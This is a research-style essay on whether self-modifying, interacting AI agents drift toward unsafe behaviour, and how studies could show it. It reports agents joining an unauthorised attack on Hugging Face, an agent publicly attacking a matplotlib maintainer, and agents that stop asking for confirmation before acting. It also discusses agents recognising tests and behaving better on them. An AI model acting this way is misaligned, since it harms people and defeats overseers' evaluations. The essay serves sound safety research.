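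The practice could persist without the agents editing their own files because it was stored on the wiki, where each new agent could pick it up. Clearing the agents' sessions or restoring their weights would not have removed it. To reset such a group, its owner would also have to restore everything the agents can write to and later read. The case is strong evidence that unattended agents can spread a practice nobody intended, but the copying doesn't show that the agents' goals changed.

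METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents joined an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) cites Shambaugh for its claim that agents able to edit their personality files have shown "personality drift" and hostility. That citation makes the case look like direct evidence that self-modification is dangerous.

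Whether this was drift depends on who wrote the relevant lines of SOUL.md, the agent's personality file. If the operator wrote lines that encouraged confrontation, the agent was following its instructions and the file hadn't drifted. If the agent added them, its own edits may have contributed to its behavior. The lines may also have mattered little either way, and the model may have been reacting to the dispute in its current context.

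The attack alone can't settle this, because any of these causes could have produced the same post. It would help if the operator remembered which lines were in the file at the start, but someone who rarely checks an agent may not. The best evidence would be dated copies of the file that show who made each change. Unless we know who wrote each line, the case shows that a deployed agent can publicly attack a person, but not that self-modification led it to do so. Even if we knew that, we couldn't be sure the agent would have behaved differently with the original file.

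There is better evidence that ordinary use can change such files. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) describes a test in which an OpenClaw agent running on the model MiniMax M2.7 had 24 rounds of routine-looking conversation about work. The conversation gradually encouraged the agent to act directly and ask for confirmation less often, and by the end the agent had written these habits into files that persist after the session. This resembles the example of an owner who complains about a needless question and ends up with an agent that never asks. But it is an illustrative case from a test designed around agents ceasing to ask for confirmation, so it doesn't show how often this happens with real owners.

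### Why published failures can't give a rate

People publish failures much more readily than uneventful runs. A maintainer attacked by an agent has a reason to write about it, while an owner whose agent has sorted email for three months without a problem usually doesn't. Published cases can therefore show that a failure is possible, but estimating how common it is also requires knowing how many agents were running and what share of incidents became public.

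Suppose the press reports 20 serious incidents in a month. The share of agents involved could be any of these, assuming one incident per agent:

| Share of incidents that become public | 10,000 agents running | 100,000 agents running |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 50 |

The same 20 reports are consistent with rates that differ by a factor of 1,000. The number of agents can be uncertain in practice. Moltbook, for example, claimed about eight times as many agents as ever posted or commented.

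Published cases can overstate or understate how often agents fail. They make failure look typical because they leave out runs where nothing went wrong, but they also miss failures that nobody notices. An agent that stops asking before it deletes files may cause no visible harm for months, and if it is unattended, the change is less likely to be noticed. Published cases therefore probably overrepresent dramatic incidents compared with a slow loss of caution.

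Reports are even less informative about change over time. Suppose an agent has a constant 0.1% chance of a serious failure each day. After 60 days, about 6% of such agents will have failed at least once, so a failure on day 60 can happen without gradual drift. If the number of agents in use doubles, the number of reports will also tend to double, even if no agent gets worse.

Developers and operators could correct much of this by publishing records of all their long-running agents, including the uneventful ones, with dated copies of editable files. The study by Lai and colleagues comes closest to such a record because it selected agents for regular activity rather than remarkable behavior. About a third of the agents it followed for at least four weeks didn't become more repetitive. But this count leaves out agents that disappeared sooner, some of which their owners may have shut down after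 noticing a problem.

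## What evidence would show that drift is possible, and that it is likely

Even a complete record of deployed agents would reveal only how many of them changed. It wouldn't reveal the cause, because owners edit their agents, providers replace models and the work itself changes. Finding the cause takes an experiment, while finding out how common drift is takes a representative sample. People who say that groups of agents drift may mean any of five things, and each needs its own evidence:

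| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Drift can happen | One case that recurs when researchers repeat it, with a paired control that doesn't change in the same way |
| Drift accumulates | The same test on several dates, in several groups |
| Self-modification causes it | Identical groups, some of which researchers pick at random to be able to modify themselves |
| Interaction adds to it | The same agents working alone, with the same amount of work |
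| Drift is likely in ordinary use | The share of groups that drift, on tasks that nobody chose because they produce drift |

### Showing that drift can happen

The first claim is the easiest to establish. Suppose researchers start ten identical groups, let five of them modify themselves, and find that exactly those five drift. There are 252 ways to divide ten groups into two fives, so the probability of a perfect split by chance, in either direction, is less than 1%. With three groups on each side, that probability is 10%. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) treated one of their comparisons as exploratory for this reason in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*.

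Researchers who search for a failure have to repeat it after they find it, because it may have happened by chance. In *SEABENCH*, Das and colleagues looked for tasks on which a self-modifying agent broke a safety rule and its unmodified twin didn't, and revised each task up to five times. Suppose self-modification had no effect, and both agents had a 25% chance of failing on every version. One attempt would still produce this result 19% of the time (0.25 × 0.75), and at least one of six attempts, counting the original task and five revisions, would produce it 71% of the time. Das and colleagues also had a language model check whether each failure could be traced to an earlier edit, which should remove some of these coincidences. Rerunning every discovered case on new pairs of agents would remove more.

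The count of all attempts, including those with task wording that the search discarded, is better evidence. The self-modifying agents failed in 32% of 3,435 attempts and the unmodified ones in 24%. The search still steered the wording towards making the self-modifying agent fail, so the gap could be smaller on tasks chosen without a search.

### Showing that it accumulates, and what causes it

A single test after four weeks can't distinguish a group whose refusal rate fell 8 points on the first day from one whose rate is falling 2 points a week.

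Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, had agents save lessons from harmless household tasks and measured every 20 steps how often they carried out harmful instructions. For all seven models, the rate rose sharply at first and then mostly levelled off above its starting point. Runs of more than 800 steps showed some further decline in safety. Because most of the damage came early, testing an agent after its first few days could catch most of it, while testing only before deployment would miss it.

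To show that self-modification causes drift, researchers have to decide which agents can modify themselves. Chen and colleagues describe a benchmark, PASB, in which agents chose what to save. The agents later failed in 71.9% of the episodes in which they had saved something and in 45.0% of the others. This 27-point difference doesn't measure the effect of saving, because the situations that prompt an agent to save a claim may also be the ones it handles badly.

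Saved lessons also make the context longer, which could be harmful in itself. Zhao and colleagues tested this by replacing the lessons with padding of the same length. GPT-4o complied with 37% of a set of harmful web-browsing tasks before it had any lessons, 51% with them and 38% with the padding. This suggests that the content of the lessons caused almost all of the increase.

### One experiment for the causes

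A single experiment can test everything except how common drift is in ordinary use. It has four conditions:

| | Cannot modify themselves | Can modify themselves |
|---|---|---|
| **Work alone** | Fixed agents, separately | Self-modifying agents, separately |
| **Interact** | Fixed agents in a group | Self-modifying agents in a group |

The researchers set up a group of ten agents and save a snapshot of everything that could affect its behaviour, including shared files, memory and the exact model version. They make many copies, randomly assign each copy to a condition, and give all of them the same ordinary work for four weeks.

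On days 0, 1, 3, 7, 14 and 28, the researchers copy every agent again and give the new copies a fixed test. These copies can't make lasting changes, and the researchers delete them afterwards, while the originals carry on working. Das and colleagues likewise switched off self-modification during their safety tests. This precaution stops agents from saving lessons about the test, so researchers can use the same questions on every date. They should also test the day-0 snapshot each time. If its score changes, the provider has probably altered the model.

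Where agents interact, testing them one at a time isn't enough. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that such tests can't detect selection, because competition may favour unsafe behaviour in the population even when every agent is adequately safe. Researchers should therefore also copy whole groups and let each copy decide which agent does which test task. If the agents score as well as before individually but the group does worse, the cause may be how the group assigns work or how the agents pass it to each other.

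To measure how much interaction makes agents drift, a study needs to compare interacting agents with agents that do an equal amount of work alone. A comparison with idle agents will overstate the effect of interaction. Zheng and colleagues gave eight copies of a model opposing briefs about how to divide a budget and let them talk for 30 rounds. Before and after, the agents answered a personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets. In one scenario, their answers shifted by a total of 1.68 points, compared with 0.76 for agents that had the briefs but did nothing and 1.45 for agents that spent the 30 rounds writing alone. About three-quarters of the apparent effect of interaction therefore appeared in agents that had no partner, and the rest was small enough to be chance.

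Fixed agents may have fewer safety failures simply because they complete less work. In *SEABENCH* they completed 36% of the test tasks, compared with 47% for the self-modifying agents. An agent that gets stuck before writing an email can't leak information in it. Researchers should record completed tasks along with safety failures, so that they can tell whether an agent avoided failures because it was careful or because it got stuck.

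After the last test, the researchers restore the original files in half of the self-modifying groups and only restart the others. If the drift disappears only in the restored groups, it was stored in the files. The researchers have to restore the whole snapshot, not just delete the notes that look bad. Chen and colleagues cite an attack called SkillJack. Of the attempts that succeeded through a saved skill, 80% still worked after the records that the skill came from were deleted. Chen and colleagues also recommend letting repaired agents resume learning and then repeating the tests, since a good score right after a repair doesn't show that the repair will last. If the restored groups drift again in the same way, the researchers have also replicated the original result.

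This would show that the files are responsible, but not which file. Das and colleagues note that identifying the file requires comparing two agents that differ in only one edit.

### When two causes make each other worse

Suppose the four conditions end with these failure rates:

| | Cannot modify themselves | Can modify themselves |
|---|---|---|
| **Work alone** | 20% | 28% |
| **Interact** | 25% | 45% |

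Self-modification adds 8 points for agents that work alone and 20 points for agents in a group. Statisticians call this 12-point difference the interaction term. It measures how much the effect of self-modification depends on whether the agents work in a group, not how much they interact.

If the last figure were 33%, the term would be zero, and the effects of the two causes would add up. If it were 29%, the term would be −4 points, perhaps because teammates repair some of one another's bad edits. With the 45% in the table, a developer who had tested only self-modifying agents alone and fixed agents alone and in groups would predict 33% for the combination, which is 12 points too low. The developer could discover this error only by testing self-modifying agents in groups.

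### Has the goal changed, or only a habit?

An agent that has stopped asking for confirmation may have a new habit, a false belief that its owner has approved everything, or a new goal of finishing sooner. In most situations all three produce the same behaviour, so the test has to include situations in which they don't:

| Test | Habit of not asking | False belief about approval | Goal of finishing sooner |
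|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the owner is the quickest way to finish | Doesn't ask | Doesn't ask | Asks |
| The owner says that there was never any approval | Still doesn't ask | Starts asking | Looks for another way to save time |
| A new kind of task has a fast but harmful shortcut | Behaves as before | Behaves as before | Takes the shortcut |

The top row is the most informative because an agent with the changed goal behaves better there than the other two. Real agents will be less clear-cut, and one might have both the habit and the goal. Researchers should write down their predictions before running the tests, because someone who looks for a goal afterwards can find one in almost any set of results.

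*Technical Report* used the same principle in its trading simulation, but tested only goals given in a prompt. Goals acquired in training are harder to test because nobody has a written statement of them to compare with the agent's behaviour. The best available substitute is the day-0 snapshot's behaviour on the same tests.

### Agents that recognise a test

All of this assumes that agents behave the same way in tests as they do at work. Suppose the true failure rates are 32% for self-modifying agents and 24% for fixed ones, but the self-modifying agents have learned to recognise half of the tests and behave perfectly on those. Their measured rate is then 16%, so they look safer than the fixed agents even though they fail more often at work. The digital organisms that stopped replicating when they detected a test environment caused this kind of error.

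If both kinds of agent recognise half of the tests, their order is still correct, but the gap shrinks to 16% versus 12%, and detecting the gap takes more than twice as many tests.

Researchers can make a test harder for the agents to recognize by building it from requests the group actually received, with the details changed. The test environment also has to look normal. If a copied agent gets an error whenever it tries to save a file, it may work out that something is unusual, so it's better to let it save to a temporary folder that is deleted afterward. To check the test, researchers can have a separate model try to tell test tasks from ordinary ones. If it does no better than guessing, the agents probably have few clues, although agents that have worked in the same place for a month may notice things an outsider would miss.

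Agents in a group can also share what they know about tests, as the agents on the public wiki did when they helped one another with a timed test. The temporary copies therefore shouldn't have access to anything the working agents can read.

### How many groups would it take?

The 32% and 24% from *SEABENCH* are a reasonable guide to the size of effect that a study should be able to detect. With independent tests, the number needed in each arm (each of the two conditions compared) is

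$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning that the study has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The result is 7.85 × 0.40 / 0.0064, or about 490 tests per arm.

Tests of agents in the same group aren't independent, because one lesson that the agents copy from each other can cause ten failures. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) illustrates the mistake of treating related results as independent with a network simulation, in which a million data packets from one run are only one experimental unit.

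Medical and educational researchers face the same problem when they assign whole hospitals or classes to a treatment. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the usual correction, which multiplies the sample size by the design effect:

$$DE = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of agents in each group, and $\rho$ is the correlation between agents in the same group. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* confirms that the formula also works for yes-or-no outcomes, provided the groups are the same size.

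With ten agents per group, one test each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The study then needs 490 × 5.5, or about 2,700 agents per arm, which is 270 groups. A correlation of 0.5 is high. When 28% of agents fail on average, it means that an agent whose teammate has failed has a 64% chance of failing too. The number of groups depends heavily on this assumption:

| Correlation within a group | Groups per arm, 10 agents each | Groups per arm, 100 agents each |
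|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 5 |
| 0.13 | 106 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 270 | 248 |
| 1 | 490 | 490 |

At a correlation of 0.5, making each group ten times larger reduces the number of groups needed by only 22, so money is better spent on more groups than on bigger ones.

Zheng and colleagues found correlations between −0.08 and 0.13, so 0.5 may be too cautious. But they measured changes in questionnaire answers after a conversation, and agents that copy one another's files for weeks could easily be more alike. Researchers can't take a value from *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), which uses the same statistic to measure how consistently an agent performs when it repeats a task.

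Running hundreds of tests on each agent measures each group's failure rate precisely, so the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between groups. Each arm then needs about $15.7\,(\sigma/\delta)^2$ groups, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between groups and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. This formula matches Bjarnason and colleagues' table for repeated runs of a single agent. At their median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a difference of 2 points takes nine runs per agent, and detecting a difference of 1 point takes 36.

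Unchanged agents vary so little that a handful of runs would be enough to detect a difference of 8 points. Groups that have developed separately for a month will probably vary much more. If their failure rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting the same difference takes about 25 groups per arm. If the standard deviation is 20 points, it takes about 100. A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 32 points, so that study would need about 245 groups even with unlimited testing.

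Nobody knows the right figure, so a pilot study should come first. Ten groups in each condition would give a rough estimate. This is feasible, at least in simulation, since *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) ran the same simulated forum 30 times, with 30 days in each run. Smaller studies are common, however. *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation of agents that need energy to survive, used five runs per setting and acknowledges that this limits its statistical power. With so few groups, the standard formulas can also overestimate power. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* suggests adding groups or calculating power by simulation, particularly when the outcome is rare.

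The interaction term takes the most groups to measure because it combines the noise from four conditions instead of two. If all four are equally noisy, detecting an 8-point interaction takes twice as many groups per condition as detecting a simple difference of 8 points, and detecting a 4-point interaction takes eight times as many. A first study could probably detect the interaction only if self-modification is far more harmful in groups than in single agents.

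### From possible to likely

To show that drift is likely in ordinary use, researchers need a random sample of the groups that people actually run, with their usual models, instructions and tasks. They have to count every group they select, including those that owners shut down early. An experiment in which all the groups came from one snapshot and did one kind of work wouldn't be enough, even if it were perfect and had 270 groups per arm.

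Researchers also have to define "likely" before they look at the results. It could mean that more than half of groups drift by at least 5 points within a month. They also need to compare self-modifying groups with fixed ones. If 30% of self-modifying groups drift that much and 25% of fixed groups do, then drift is fairly common but self-modification contributes little to it.

Finding no drift in a small number of groups is only weak evidence that drift is rare. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no drift in 50 groups is $(1-p)^{50}$, which stays above 5% until $p$ reaches 5.8%. Fifty groups without drift are therefore compatible with a true rate of about 6%. By the same 5% standard, ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299 groups without drift, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes 2,995. Counting the 500 agents in those 50 groups as independent would give a limit of 0.6%, which is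 ten times too low if agents in a group drift together. The limit also covers only the length of the run, so groups that show no drift in a one-month test could still drift in the second month.

How often drift does harm is a separate question from how likely drift is. Lessons from GPT-4o's own work raised its compliance with harmful tasks from 37% to 51%, but the change would seldom show in ordinary work, where few requests are harmful. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the 14-point increase adds one failure per 7,100 requests or so. A group that handles 500 requests a day would produce one extra failure about every two weeks. Whether that is tolerable depends on how serious the failures are.

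### How the existing studies score

The table rates the main studies by what their comparisons can support. "Partly" means that the evidence favors the claim but another explanation remains, or that the evidence covers only a narrow kind of change.

| Study | Can happen | Accumulates | Self-modification causes it | Interaction adds to it | Likely in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Technical Report* | Yes, when goals conflict | Partly | Not tested | Not tested, apart from inherited records | No |
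| Menon and colleagues | Yes | Not in newer models working alone | Not tested | Yes, through inherited work | No |
| Shao and colleagues | Yes | Not tested | Partly | Not tested | No |
| Das and colleagues | Yes | Not tested | Yes, on tasks found by a search | Not tested | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | Partly, mostly an early rise | Yes, for saved lessons | Not tested | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Partly | Partly | No control | No control | No |
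| Ashery and colleagues | Yes, for harmless conventions | No, it stops at agreement | Not tested | Partly | No |
| Zheng and colleagues | Yes, in questionnaire answers | Not tested | Not tested | Partly | No |
| Akkil and colleagues | Partly | Partly | Not separated | Not separated | No |
| Lai and colleagues | Partly, for repetition | Yes, over four weeks | Not separated | Not separated | Partly |
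| Rath | No | No | No | No | No |

Rath compares 50 workflows with 50 matched controls for each remedy he tests. The design is otherwise respectable, but the workflows weren't real. Akkil and colleagues' simulated towns provide only partial evidence of accumulation because the daily counts come from one run of each town. Only Lai and colleagues have evidence about ordinary use, but it concerns repetition, which isn't a safety failure.
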